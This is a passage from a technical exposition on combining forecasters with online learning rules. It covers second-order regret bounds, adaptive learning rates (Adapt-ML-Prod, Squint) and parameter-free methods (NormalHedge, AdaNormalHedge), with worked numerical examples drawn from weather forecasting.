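$$\exp\!\big(\eta_i\,(e^{-\eta_i}\,\bar\ell_t - \ell_{i,t})\big),$$

where $\bar\ell_t$ is the weighted average loss of the awake forecasters. Sleepers keep their weights. For losses between 0 and 1 and rates of at most 1, *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* states the guarantee as

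$$R_T(i) \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta_i} + 1.72\,\eta_i\,L_i + 1.72 \ln N,$$

where $L_i$ is forecaster $i$'s total loss over its awake rounds. (The constant is $e - 1$.) Only forecaster $i$'s own rate and own losses appear, so we can tune each rate without affecting the bounds for the others.

With 20 forecasters and the best rate, the bound for a forecaster awake in 50 rounds is at most 37, even if its loss was 1 every time. If its average loss was 0.2, the bound is 19.5. In a record of 1,000 rounds, that is hardly better than the 20.3 from a single rate. In one of 10,000 rounds, the single-rate bound for the same forecaster rises to 61.5, which is useless, while the bound from separate rates stays at 19.5.

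But the best rate depends on the total loss over the awake rounds, which nobody knows at the start. Christopher Tosh and Daniel Hsu faced this problem in 2022, when they used the rule to make one predictor work well on many groups of cases. In *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, they had to set aside half of their data to estimate how often each forecaster would be awake. A weather service can't make such an estimate for a model that starts next month.

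### Rates that adjust themselves: Adapt-ML-Prod

*A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* removes the need for advance knowledge with a rule called Adapt-ML-Prod, short for an adaptive product rule with multiple learning rates. It works with each forecaster's advantage over the combination,

$$r_{i,t} = \bar\ell_t - \ell_{i,t},$$

which is positive when the forecaster did better than the awake forecasters' weighted average. Under the filling rule, a sleeper has the combiner's loss, so its $r_{i,t}$ is 0.

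It is easiest to start with fixed rates. An awake forecaster's share of the forecast is proportional to $\eta_i w_i$, and after the outcome its weight becomes $w_i(1 + \eta_i r_{i,t})$. The proof takes three steps:

1. The total weight never changes. In each round it changes by $\sum_i \eta_i w_i r_{i,t}$, which is proportional to the awake forecasters' weighted average advantage, and that average is zero by definition.
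2. So no weight can exceed 1. Since forecaster $i$ starts at $1/N$, the logarithms $\ln(1 + \eta_i r_{i,t})$ add up to at most $\ln N$.
3. For $x \ge -1/2$, $\ln(1+x) \ge x - x^2$. If $\eta_i \le 1/2$, this gives $\eta_i R_T(i) - \eta_i^2 V_T(i) \le \ln N$, where $V_T(i) = \sum_t r_{i,t}^2$.

Dividing by $\eta_i$ yields

$$R_T(i) \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta_i} + \eta_i\,V_T(i).$$

This second-order bound depends on the sum of squared loss differences $V_T(i)$ instead of the number of rounds. If we knew $V_T(i)$, the best rate would be $\sqrt{\ln N / V_T(i)}$, which gives a bound of $2\sqrt{V_T(i)\ln N}$ as long as that rate is at most 1/2.

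Adapt-ML-Prod estimates $V_T(i)$ from the rounds so far and sets

$$\eta_{i,t} = \min\left\{\frac12,\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{1 + V_t(i)}}\right\}.$$

The rate can only fall. After each fall, the rule also rescales the weight:

$$w_{i,t} = \big(w_{i,t-1}\,(1 + \eta_{i,t-1}\,r_{i,t})\big)^{\eta_{i,t}/\eta_{i,t-1}}.$$

Raising a forecaster's weight to the power $\eta'/\eta$ changes its learning rate without changing its record, because it turns $e^{\eta \times \text{record}}$ into $e^{\eta' \times \text{record}}$. Restarting the whole rule whenever some forecaster's $V$ doubles would be simpler, but it would multiply the bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{N \ln T}$, about 12 for 20 forecasters and 1,000 rounds.

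Here is one update with three forecasters, in the middle of a record. C is asleep.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| $V$ before | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 0.316 | 0.428 | 0.500 |
| Share of the forecast | 0.526 | 0.474 | asleep |
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.8 | none |
| Advantage $r$ | 0.285 | −0.315 | 0 |
| Weight × $(1 + \eta r)$ | 0.327 | 0.173 | 0.250 |
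| New learning rate | 0.315 | 0.424 | 0.500 |
| New weight | 0.328 | 0.176 | 0.250 |

The weighted average loss is 0.526 × 0.2 + 0.474 × 0.8 = 0.485, which gives the two advantages. The total weight of A and B is 0.500 both before the round and after the multiplication. Applying the power then increases it slightly, to 0.504, because raising a weight below 1 to a power below 1 makes it larger. If all three are awake in the next round, C gets 41% of the forecast and A gets 34%, although A has more weight, because the shares also depend on the learning rates.

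Those small increases in total weight are the cost of changing the rates. *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* shows that they add up to at most a multiple of $N \ln T$. Only the logarithm of the total weight enters the regret bound, so the cost is of order $\ln\ln T$. The full guarantee with equal starting weights is

$$R_T(i) \le \frac{C}{\sqrt{\ln N}}\sqrt{1 + V_T(i)} + 2C, \qquad C = 3\ln N + \ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{N}{2e}\big(1 + \ln(T+1)\big)\Big).$$

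For 20 forecasters and 1,000 rounds, this comes to $7.2\sqrt{1+V_T(i)} + 24.8$.

### What a second-order bound buys

Rounds in which a forecaster sleeps add nothing to its $V_T(i)$. Other refined bounds lack this property under the filling rule. A well-known one replaces $T$ with the forecaster's total loss, which helps when losses are small. But the filling rule assigns a sleeping forecaster the combiner's loss, so its total includes losses from rounds it slept through. If everyone's average loss is about 0.2, a forecaster awake for 50 of 1,000 rounds has a total loss of about 10 in those rounds, but the bound would use about 200.

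Differences also cancel out the difficulty of a round. If a storm adds 0.3 to everybody's loss, no $r_{i,t}$ changes.

The bound also improves when attendance is partial. Each squared difference is multiplied by the square of the forecaster's confidence, which lies between 0 and 1. If a forecaster always reports 0.1, the square-root term and the regret that the guarantee covers are both a tenth of what they would be at full confidence. The corresponding term in Blum and Mansour's bound shrinks only to about a third, because it contains the unsquared confidence under the square root.

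The largest gain comes when one forecaster is steadily better than the rest. Suppose that in every round its expected loss is lower than every other forecaster's by at least $\alpha$, whatever happened before. Let $q_t$ be the share of the forecast that goes to the others, and let $S$ be the sum of $q_t$ over all rounds. The combiner's expected regret against the best forecaster is at least $\alpha q_t$ in each round, so over the whole record it is at least $\alpha S$. But the loss difference in a round is at most $q_t$, so $V$ is at most $S$, and a second-order bound keeps the regret below $2\sqrt{S \ln N}$. Both can hold only if

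$$\alpha S \le 2\sqrt{S \ln N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S \le \frac{4 \ln N}{\alpha^2} \quad\text{and the regret is at most}\quad \frac{4 \ln N}{\alpha}.$$

As the weight moves to the best forecaster, the differences shrink, so the regret stops growing. *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* proves this for any method with such a bound, with slightly larger constants. It assumes that every forecaster is awake in every round, but the argument also works over the best forecaster's awake rounds if that forecaster is better by $\alpha$ than every other awake forecaster.

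The constant limit can still be large. With 20 forecasters and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is 120. The general bound of $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ stays below 120 for about the first 9,600 rounds, so the second-order argument adds nothing until then. After 100,000 rounds the general bound is 387. With $\alpha = 0.3$ the limit is 40, and the two bounds cross after about 1,070 rounds.

### Bernstein Online Aggregation

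Wintenberger (2014), in *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation*, builds the squared differences into exponential weights. With a single rate, each weight changes by the factor

$$e^{\eta r_{i,t} - \eta^2 r_{i,t}^2}.$$

The rule is named after Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of a random sum to bound the probability that the sum is far from its mean. The rule's bound has the same form as the product rule's, $(\ln N)/\eta + \eta V_T(i)$, provided $\eta$ times the largest difference is at most 1/2. The two updates are closely related, since $e^{x - x^2} \le 1 + x$ whenever $x \ge -1/2$.

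The squared term penalizes a forecaster for any difference from the combination, whether better or worse. At $\eta = 1/2$, an advantage of 1 multiplies the weight by 1.28 and a disadvantage of 1 multiplies it by 0.47. A forecaster that has one of each keeps 61% of its original weight, whereas ordinary exponential weights would leave its weight unchanged.

Wintenberger had a statistical reason for this penalty. Suppose the rounds are independent draws from one source, and we stop learning after $T$ rounds and average the combinations from all $T$ rounds to predict new cases. For losses such as the squared error over a bounded range, the smallest achievable excess loss over the best forecaster is of order $(\ln N)/T$. Exponential weights achieves this rate on average but not with high probability, because an unusual sample can make its excess much larger. Wintenberger proved that his rule achieves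 the rate with high probability, and it was the first online rule to do so. For 20 forecasters and 1,000 rounds, $(\ln N)/T$ is 0.003, and the slower rate $\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$ is 0.055.

The same penalty has a drawback when conditions change. Pfitzner and colleagues, who used the rule for temperatures, point out that it stabilises the weights by favouring forecasters close to the combination. Forecasters that run too cold or too warm on average soon have weights near zero, and their weights can't recover quickly in the few days when they are right.

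To let forecasters sleep, they apply the filling rule. With slope losses, the resulting bound against a mixture with weights $u_i$ is of order

$$\sum_{i=1}^N u_i \sqrt{\sum_{t:\, i \in E_t} \big(g_t\,(x_{i,t} - \hat y_t)\big)^2},$$

where $g_t$ is the slope of the loss at the combined forecast $\hat y_t$. A round counts for little if the combination was nearly right, since $g_t$ is then small, or if forecaster $i$ agreed with it.

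### Squint: averaging over learning rates

Adapt-ML-Prod and Wintenberger's adaptive version keep one estimate of the best rate for each forecaster. Squint, the rule in Koolen and van Erven's *Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games* (2015), instead uses every learning rate between 0 and 1/2 and averages the results, so it doesn't need to estimate the best one.

For each forecaster, Squint stores just two numbers, the awake-round regret $R$ and the sum of squares $V$. The quantity $e^{\eta R - \eta^2 V}$ measures how well the forecaster has done from the viewpoint of one rate $\eta$. In the version that Koolen and van Erven recommend, the weight is the prior weight times the area under this curve:

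$$w_i \propto p_i \int_0^{1/2} e^{\eta R(i) - \eta^2 V(i)}\,d\eta.$$

Three forecasters with equal prior weights show what this does:

| Forecaster | $R$ | $V$ | Curve at $\eta = 0.1$ | At $\eta = 0.25$ | At $\eta = 0.5$ | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 | 2 | 1.32 | 1.87 | 2.72 | 0.93 |
| Erratic | 3 | 20 | 1.11 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| New | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The steady and the erratic forecaster have each beaten the combination by a total of 3. This lead justifies more weight for the steady forecaster at every learning rate, but for the erratic one only at low rates, because at a high rate its lead could easily be luck. The erratic forecaster ends up with a third of the steady one's weight, and less than a newcomer's.

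The proof works for any prior distribution over rates $\eta$ between 0 and 1/2. Let each forecaster's weight be its prior weight times the average of $\eta\,e^{\eta R - \eta^2 V}$ under that distribution, and let $\Phi$ be the average of $e^{\eta R - \eta^2 V}$ over all rates and all forecasters, using the prior weights. $\Phi$ starts at 1, and each round multiplies each term by $e^{\eta r - \eta^2 r^2}$, which is at most $1 + \eta r$. So $\Phi$ rises by at most the average of $\eta\,r\,e^{\eta R - \eta^2 V}$, and the weights make that average zero. $\Phi$ therefore never exceeds 1, so no forecaster can have a large $R$ with a small $V$.

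We can read off a bound directly if the distribution is a finite list of $G$ equally likely rates. Each term of the average is then at most $NG$, so for every forecaster and every rate on the list,

$$R_T(i) \le \frac{\ln N + \ln G}{\eta} + \eta\,V_T(i).$$

Not knowing the best rate raises the bound as much as having $G$ times as many forecasters, where $G$ is the number of rates we try. If we start at 1/2 and keep halving, some rate in the list is always within a factor of two of the best. This takes 11 rates for 1,000 rounds and 21 for a million. The length of the list grows like $\ln T$, and its effect on the bound grows like the logarithm of that length, which explains the $\ln\ln T$ in all these results.

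The formula with the integral corresponds to a prior density proportional to $1/\eta$, which puts the same mass between 1/4 and 1/2 as between 1/8 and 1/4. This density integrates to infinity, so it isn't a probability distribution, but the weights contain an extra factor $\eta$ that cancels the $1/\eta$ and keeps them finite. A uniform density would give a penalty of order $\ln V$ instead of $\ln\ln T$, because it puts too little mass on the low rates needed for a long record.

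The area has a closed form in terms of the error function, the integral of the bell curve. But for a forecaster with a very negative $R$, the formula subtracts two numbers that agree to many digits, and the result may round to zero. Koolen and van Erven give a stable way to compute the area, and using the list of rates instead also avoids the problem.

Squint's guarantee, like the one for the logarithmic score, is tighter against the average of a group of good forecasters than against the single best one. Methods in the NormalHedge family, which weight forecasters by regret without a learning rate, share this property, but their guarantees lack the second-order term. The guarantee for Wintenberger's version with separate rates does not improve for groups in this way, and he left open whether it could.

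### How large the bounds are

The closed-form version of Squint satisfies, with equal prior weights,

$$R_T(i) \le \sqrt{2V_T(i)}\,\Big(1 + \sqrt{2\ln\!\big(N(\tfrac12 + \ln(T+1))\big)}\Big) + 5\ln\!\big(1 + N(1 + 2\ln(T+1))\big).$$

*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* has two newer bounds. Each depends on

$$K_T = \sqrt{\ln N + \ln\big(1 + \tfrac12\ln(1+T)\big)}.$$

The paper's version of Adapt-ML-Prod multiplies every rate by a common factor that rises slowly as the record grows. The resulting bound is $4K_T\sqrt{1+V_T(i)} + 4K_T^2 + 2\ln N$. In its leading term, the increase due to unknown rates is of order $\sqrt{\ln\ln T}$ instead of $\ln\ln T$. The paper also completes Blum and Mansour's method by making each rate depend on how many rounds the forecaster has been awake so far. The regret after $n$ awake rounds is then at most $5K_T\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{\ln N}$.

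The table compares these results for 20 forecasters and losses between 0 and 1. In the short record, a forecaster is awake for 50 rounds out of 1,000, and its loss differs from the combiner's by up to 1. The long record has 100,000 rounds, about eleven years of hourly forecasts. The forecaster is awake for 5,000 of them, and its loss differs from the combiner's by up to 0.1. In both cases $V$ is at most 50.

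| | Short record | Long record |
|---|---|---|
| Largest regret possible | 50 | 500 |
| Specialist rule, one rate, record length known | 20 | 203 |
| Blum and Mansour's method, rates from attendance (2026) | 77 | 785 |
| Adapt-ML-Prod (2014) | 76 | 79 |
| Adapt-ML-Prod (2026) | 84 | 89 |
| Squint, closed form | 70 | 74 |
| Squint, list of halvings | 34 | 36 |

In the short record, most of the self-adjusting methods have bounds above 50, so they guarantee nothing about this forecaster, and the specialist rule with one rate has the best bound. In the long record, the specialist rule's bound is ten times higher, while the second-order bounds are almost unchanged. In theory, separate rates can therefore help an office with years of hourly data a lot, but they have little to offer one with a few hundred questions. These are worst-case bounds, and the methods usually do much better.

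The 2026 version of Adapt-ML-Prod has the larger bound in both columns. Its bound grows more slowly with $T$, but its leading constant is 4 instead of 3. For 20 forecasters, its leading factor becomes smaller only when the number of rounds has hundreds of billions of digits. The attendance-based bound doesn't shrink when the differences are small. With 1,000 rounds, it is informative only for forecasters that were awake at least 116 times.

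The list of halvings gives the lowest bound among the self-adjusting methods because its proof is tighter than the proofs for the smooth versions. If the number of rounds is unknown, the list can be infinite, with prior weight $1/(k(k+1))$ on the rate $2^{-k}$. These weights sum to 1, and the bound is about 32 in both records.

### Errors of unknown size

So far every loss has been between 0 and 1. To put real losses in that range, we have to divide them by the largest possible loss, which nobody knows exactly for temperatures or electricity demand.

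Underestimating the largest possible error can break the rule. Suppose an office assumes that no forecast is ever off by more than 10 degrees and divides squared errors by 100. A forecast that misses by 20 degrees then has a scaled loss of 4. If the combiner's scaled loss is 0.5, the forecaster's disadvantage is 3.5. At a rate of 1/2, Adapt-ML-Prod multiplies the forecaster's weight by $1 - 1.75 = -0.75$, giving a meaningless negative weight. The exponential rules keep the weight positive, but the inequality behind their proofs fails.

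Guessing the largest loss too high is safer than guessing it too low. In the original units, with an assumed largest loss of $L$, Adapt-ML-Prod's bound for 20 forecasters and 1,000 rounds becomes $7.2\sqrt{L^2 + V_T(i)} + 24.8\,L$, where $V_T(i)$ now contains the unscaled differences. Because $L$ doesn't multiply $V_T(i)$, the guess matters less as the record grows. With a single rate from the usual formula, the whole bound is proportional to $L$, as in the example of the Slovakian forecasters.

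Wintenberger's adaptive version learns the range during the record, separately for each forecaster. It finds the smallest power of two that is at least as large as any loss difference so far, and doubles it to get a range $E_i$. The rate is then

$$\eta_i = \min\left\{\frac{1}{E_i},\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{V(i)}}\right\}.$$

If a forecaster's largest difference so far is 5, the next power of two is 8, the range is 16 and the rate is at most 1/16. If this forecaster's loss then exceeds the combiner's by 30, the range grows to 64 and the rate falls to 1/64 or less. The old rate was too high for such a miss, so the rule adds an extra penalty equal to the new range. The miss therefore adds $\tfrac{1}{2}[30 \times (1 + 30/16) + 64]$, or about 75, to the forecaster's running score. A score of 75 multiplies the weight by 0.31 at a rate of 1/64, compared with 0.009 at a rate of 1/16.

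The range never shrinks, so after one wild miss the rule permanently reacts more slowly to that forecaster. The other forecasters' ranges stay the same unless the miss was bad enough to move the combination away from them too. Because the range at least doubles each time it grows, the extra penalties add up to at most eight times the largest difference.

Wintenberger's bound has larger constants. For 20 forecasters, 1,000 rounds and differences that turn out to be at most 1, it is about $14.6\sqrt{V_T(i)} + 61$, roughly twice the bound for Adapt-ML-Prod with the range known. The user still has to choose the smallest range worth caring about, but this choice has almost no effect on the bound. The figures above assume a smallest range of about a thousandth, and a millionth would give $15.2\sqrt{V_T(i)} + 65$.

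No method's bound can avoid a term proportional to the largest error. If two forecasters have equal weights in the first round and one makes an enormous error, the combiner loses half of that amount under a linear loss, with no earlier rounds to learn from. Rules with one shared learning rate that adapt to the range of the losses date back to work by Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz in 2007. Their bounds contain the spread of the losses among all awake forecasters, so a forecaster that is rarely awake gets no better guarantee than the rest. Koolen and van Erven left open how to make Squint adapt to the range.

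## Weighting by past regret, with no learning rate

Adapt-ML-Prod keeps adjusting a learning rate for each forecaster, and Squint averages over many rates. Other rules have no learning rate. They use a fixed formula to turn each forecaster's awake-round regret so far, $R_i$, into a weight. Researchers call these rules parameter-free.

### The potential method

The formula comes from an increasing function $\phi$, the potential, which assigns a number to every regret. An awake forecaster's weight is proportional to the slope $\phi'(R_i)$. After the round, the forecaster's regret changes by $r_{i,t}$, the weighted average loss of the awake forecasters minus its own loss. If these changes are small, the sum of everybody's potentials changes by roughly

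$$\sum_{i \in E_t} \phi'(R_i)\,r_{i,t} + \frac12 \sum_{i \in E_t} \phi''(R_i)\,r_{i,t}^2.$$

The first sum is zero, because the weights are proportional to $\phi'(R_i)$ and the weighted average of the $r_{i,t}$ is zero by definition. Only the second sum can raise the total, and a good choice of $\phi$ keeps it small. No forecaster's potential can exceed the total, so if the total stays low, no forecaster has large regret. Sleeping forecasters need no adjustment, because their regret doesn't change while they sleep.

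Setting $\phi(R) = e^{\eta R}$ gives the weights of the regret-weighted rule, but this function still contains the learning rate $\eta$. The rules below use other functions.

### ML-Poly

The simplest of these functions is $[R]_+^2$, where $[R]_+$ is $R$ if $R$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is $2[R]_+$, so the weight is proportional to the regret itself, and a forecaster that has done worse than the combination gets nothing. ML-Poly, a polynomial rule with multiple learning rates, also divides by one plus the forecaster's sum of squared differences:

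$$p_{i,t+1} \propto \frac{[R_t(i)]_+}{1 + V_t(i)}.$$

The divisor acts as a learning rate, but the program computes it from the record.

On the four-round table, ML-Poly starts with equal weights. After round 1, A's regret is 0.05 and B's is −0.05. In round 3 neither B nor C has positive regret, so ML-Poly uses equal weights again. Before round 4, the regrets of A, B and C are 0.05, −0.15 and 0.10, so A gets a third of the weight, C two thirds and B none, though B has a loss of 0 in that round.

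The regret bound takes only a few lines. For any $R$ and $r$, $[R+r]_+^2 \le [R]_+^2 + 2[R]_+ r + r^2$. Take the sum of $[R_i]_+^2/(1+V_i)$ as the total potential. The middle terms cancel, and the divisors can only grow, so each round adds at most $r_{i,t}^2/(1+V_{t-1}(i))$ per forecaster. For losses between 0 and 1, these additions come to at most $1 + \ln(1+T)$ over $T$ rounds, so

$$R_T(i) \le \sqrt{N\,\big(1+\ln(1+T)\big)\,\big(1+V_T(i)\big)}.$$

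The bound is second-order, like Adapt-ML-Prod's, but grows with $\sqrt N$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln N}$. Going from 20 forecasters to 1,000 multiplies it by about seven, whereas the leading factor for Adapt-ML-Prod rises by about 50%. Using a higher power of the regret reduces the growth to $\sqrt{\ln N}$. Weights proportional to $[R]_+^{p-1}$ with $p = 2\ln N$ have a bound of $\sqrt{2eT(\ln N - 0.5)}$, but the user has to know $N$ to choose $p$.

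### NormalHedge

Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu (2009), in *A Parameter-free Hedging Algorithm*, removed that choice with a potential that grows faster than any power:

$$\phi(R) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{[R]_+^2}{2c}\Big), \qquad p_i \propto \frac{[R_i]_+}{c}\exp\!\Big(\frac{[R_i]_+^2}{2c}\Big).$$

All forecasters share the same scale $c$. After each round, the program searches for the value of $c$ that makes the average potential equal to $e \approx 2.718$. The rule is called NormalHedge, after the bell-shaped normal distribution.

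Suppose three forecasters have regrets of 3, 1 and −2. The required scale is $c = 2.53$, which gives potentials of 5.94, 1.22 and 1. The weights are then 0.936, 0.064 and 0.

A fixed average makes the regret bound almost immediate. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the forecasters have a regret of at least $R$, their potentials alone contribute $\varepsilon\,e^{R^2/2c}$ to the average. That can't exceed $e$, so

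$$R \le \sqrt{2c\,\big(1 + \ln(1/\varepsilon)\big)}.$$

The hard part is showing that $c$ grows slowly. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that in the long run it is at most about $3T/2$, which bounds the regret by about $\sqrt{3T(1+\ln(1/\varepsilon))}$. With 20 forecasters and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 110 against the best forecaster. Their bound for records of any length has large additional constants and gives about 590 in the same case, so it guarantees very little until the record is long.

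### Regret against the best fraction

The $\varepsilon$ in the bound sets which forecaster we compare the combiner with. We rank the forecasters by total loss, lowest first, and quantile regret is the combiner's regret to the one ranked $\varepsilon N$, rounded down. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 forecasters, that is the hundredth best. If forecasters sleep, we can rank them by awake-round regret instead, from highest to lowest.

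A quantile bound helps when many forecasters are near-duplicates, such as a hundred runs of one weather model with slightly different settings. Suppose ten distinct forecasters each appear in a hundred copies. Ordinary regret bounds contain $\ln 1000 = 6.9$, as if all thousand were distinct. But the best forecaster's copies fill the top tenth of the ranking, so the quantile bound against it contains only $\ln 10 = 2.3$. NormalHedge also gives each group of copies the same total weight as the original forecaster. In the example with three forecasters, making ten copies of each would leave the average potential and $c$ the same, so each group would share the original's weight.

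Copying forecasters does affect rules whose settings depend on $N$. Chaudhuri and colleagues ran 126 distinct forecasters for 32,768 rounds, with a few better than the rest by 0.025 per round, and then added copies of every forecaster. NormalHedge's regret did not change. A version of Hedge and the polynomial rule with $p = 2\ln N$ both reacted more strongly to small changes in the losses as $N$ grew. This raised their regret when there was more than one distinct good forecaster and lowered it when there was only one.

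Copies of bad forecasters can still weaken the guarantee. If we add ninety copies of the worst forecaster to a pool of ten distinct ones, the best goes from one in ten to one in a hundred, and its $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ rises from 2.3 to 4.6.

### AdaNormalHedge

NormalHedge's single scale $c$ is awkward when forecasters sleep, because a forecaster awake in 50 rounds has the same scale as one awake in 1,000. Luo and Schapire (2015), in *Achieving All with No Parameters*, gave each forecaster its own. In their rule, AdaNormalHedge, the scale is the total size of the forecaster's differences from the combination so far, $C_i = \sum_t |r_{i,t}|$. The potential is

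$$\Phi(R, C) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{[R]_+^2}{3C}\Big), \qquad \Phi(0,0) = 1,$$

and instead of the exact slope the weight uses the change in potential over a step of one in each direction:

$$w(R,C) = \tfrac12\big[\Phi(R+1,\,C+1) - \Phi(R-1,\,C+1)\big], \qquad p_{i,t} \propto q_i\,w(R_i, C_i).$$

Here $q_i$ is the forecaster's prior weight, and only awake forecasters take part. A sleeping forecaster's $R_i$ and $C_i$ do not change. If forecasters report a confidence between 0 and 1, the rule multiplies both the weight and $r_{i,t}$ by that confidence.

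On the four-round table with equal prior weights, every forecaster starts with $w(0,0) = \frac12(e^{1/3}-1) = 0.198$. In round 1 the regrets of A and B move by 0.05 in opposite directions, and in round 2 nothing changes. In round 3 B has 45.6% of the weight and C has 54.4%, so the average loss is 0.391. B's regret falls by 0.109 and C's rises by 0.091. Entering round 4:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
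| Regret $R_i$ | 0.050 | −0.159 | 0.091 |
| Sum of differences $C_i$ | 0.050 | 0.159 | 0.091 |
| $\Phi(R_i+1, C_i+1)$ | 1.419 | 1.226 | 1.439 |
| $\Phi(R_i-1, C_i+1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $w(R_i, C_i)$ | 0.210 | 0.113 | 0.219 |
| Weight | 0.387 | 0.208 | 0.405 |

The specialist rule with a learning rate of 1 had weights of 0.350, 0.284 and 0.366 at this point. AdaNormalHedge has shifted more weight away from B. The regret-weighted rule would need a learning rate of about 3 to produce the same ratio of A's weight to B's.

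This strong reaction weakens as a forecaster's record grows. For a new forecaster, beating the combination by 1 raises $w$ from 0.198 to 0.474. For a forecaster with $R = 10$ and $C = 100$, the same gain raises $w$ by only 16%.

### Why the total stays bounded

Take a forecaster that enters a round with $R$ and $C$ and then does better or worse than the combination by $r$, with $r$ between −1 and 1. Luo and Schapire prove that the round raises its potential by at most

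$$r\,w(R,C) + \frac32\cdot\frac{|r|}{1+C}.$$

If we multiply by the prior weights and add up the awake forecasters, the terms with $w$ cancel as before. The remaining terms come to at most $\frac32(1+\ln(1+C_i))$ for each forecaster over the whole record. The weighted total of the potentials therefore never exceeds

$$B = \tfrac52 + \tfrac32\ln(1+T),$$

which is 12.9 after 1,000 rounds and 19.8 after 100,000. Since $q_i\,\Phi(R_i,C_i)$ is at most $B$, solving for the regret gives

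$$R_T(i) \le \sqrt{3\,C_T(i)\,\Big(\ln\frac{1}{q_i} + \ln B\Big)}.$$

The full theorem covers any mixture $u$ of the forecasters. Its bound replaces $\ln(1/q_i)$ with the relative entropy $\mathrm{RE}(u\,\|\,q)$ and $C_T(i)$ with its average under $u$, and adds an extra $\ln(1+\ln N)$. For an equal mixture of some of the forecasters, the extra term is at most 1, which gives a quantile bound. A prior that favours the right forecasters makes the relative entropy smaller, which shrinks the whole bound. According to Luo and Schapire, the analysis of Adapt-ML-Prod can't benefit from a good prior in this way, because $\ln N$ multiplies its main term whatever the prior is.

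$C_T(i)$ is larger than the sum of squares $V_T(i)$ when the differences are small, but the bound keeps the main advantage of second-order bounds. If one forecaster's expected loss is always lower than the others' by at least $\alpha$, the argument for second-order bounds also works with absolute differences, and the regret against that forecaster stays below $3(\ln(1/q_i) + \ln B)/\alpha$. Luo and Schapire also tried squared differences in the scale, but their proof fails for that version, and they left open whether it works.

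### Newcomers and forecasters with no weight

A forecaster's $w$ depends only on its own record, so we can run AdaNormalHedge without knowing how many forecasters there are. With equal priors, we can set every $q_i$ to 1 in the weight formula and let newcomers join with $R = C = 0$. The $N$ in the bound's $\ln N$ then counts only the forecasters seen so far. The original NormalHedge doesn't allow this, because its scale $c$ depends on an average over all $N$ forecasters. AdaNormalHedge.TV, a version for changing conditions, relies on being able to add forecasters because it creates new copies of every forecaster in each round.

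Luo and Schapire apply the rule to decision trees, where a series of yes/no tests sends each case down one path. Each branch is a forecaster that is awake only when a case passes through it. A tree with 20 levels of tests has about 2.1 million branches, but 1,000 cases can reach at most 20,000 of them, so the logarithm in the bound is at most 9.9 instead of 14.6.

However, newcomers can get a lot of weight. A newcomer has $w = 0.198$, while a regular with $C = 100$ that is exactly level with the combination has $w = 0.0017$. If ten such regulars and one newcomer are awake, the newcomer gets 92% of the forecast. The regret-weighted rule had a similar problem after long absences. Here, the remedy is to give the newcomer a smaller prior weight. With a hundredth of the regulars' prior, it gets 11% of the forecast, but with 20 forecasters and 1,000 rounds, its regret bound for 50 awake rounds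 rises from 29 to 39.

A forecaster whose regret is −1 or lower has zero weight. The rule keeps updating its regret while it is awake, so its weight can become positive again. If every awake forecaster has zero weight, the formula divides by zero. The guarantee then holds for any forecast, so the program can use a plain average. This would happen much more often if the program scored regret with the loss of the combined forecast, because the forecasters' errors cancel and every regular forecaster could fall behind the combination. Using the average loss or the slope losses avoids this, because some awake forecaster with positive weight always does at least as well as the average.

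### A second-order bound for NormalHedge

In 2016 Yoav Freund asked whether a rule could have a quantile bound with one shared measure of variance, of the form $\sqrt{V_T \ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ for every $\varepsilon$ at once, where $V_T$ is the sum over rounds of the variance of the forecasters' losses under the combiner's own weights. Marinov and Zimmert (2021) showed that no rule can, as a side result in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*.

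Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, obtained a bound of nearly this form by computing the variance with different weights. Their potential is

$$\phi(R,\tau) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tau}}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{2\tau}\Big),$$

where negative regrets count as 0 and $\tau$ is an internal clock that the program moves forward after each round by just enough to keep the total potential constant. This function satisfies the backward heat equation, $\partial\phi/\partial\tau = -\frac12\phi''$, so moving the clock by $\Delta\tau$ lowers the total by about $\frac12\Delta\tau\sum_i\phi''(R_i,\tau)$. The losses raise it by about $\frac12\sum_i \phi''(R_i,\tau)\,r_i^2$. The two cancel when

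$$\Delta\tau = \sum_i q_i\,r_i^2, \qquad q_i = \frac{\phi''(R_i,\tau)}{\sum_j \phi''(R_j,\tau)}.$$

The clock therefore measures a variance. Its weights $q_i$, which are not prior weights, come from the curvature of the potential, while the forecast weights come from its slope. The name NormalHedge.BH refers to the heat equation.

With a constant total, the quantile argument for the original NormalHedge gives a regret of at most $\sqrt{\tau(\ln(\tau/\tau_0) + 2\ln(1/\varepsilon))}$, where $\tau_0$ is the clock's starting value. Because real rounds are not infinitely small, the clock can run up to twice as fast as the variance. The theorem states

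$$R \le \sqrt{(\tau_0 + 2V_T)\,\big(\ln(\tau_0+2V_T) + 2\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big)}, \qquad \tau_0 = \max\{512\,e^2L^2\ln N,\ 1\},$$

where $L$ is the largest difference between two forecasters' losses in a round. For 20 forecasters and $L = 1$, $\tau_0$ is about 11,300, so the bound against the best forecaster is never below 417. Freund, Harvey and colleagues report that they have since removed the extra logarithm and have matching upper and lower bounds of order $\sqrt{(V_T+\ln N)\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$, with the details to follow in a journal version.

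The impossibility result doesn't rule this out. The new bound has the forbidden form only once $V_T$ exceeds $\ln N$, and Marinov and Zimmert's construction doesn't cover that case. The result also concerns variance under the combiner's own weights, which can differ greatly from variance under the curvature weights. When the combiner has all its weight on one forecaster, the variance under its own weights is zero, even if a hundred others are catching up in that round. The curvature weights include those others.

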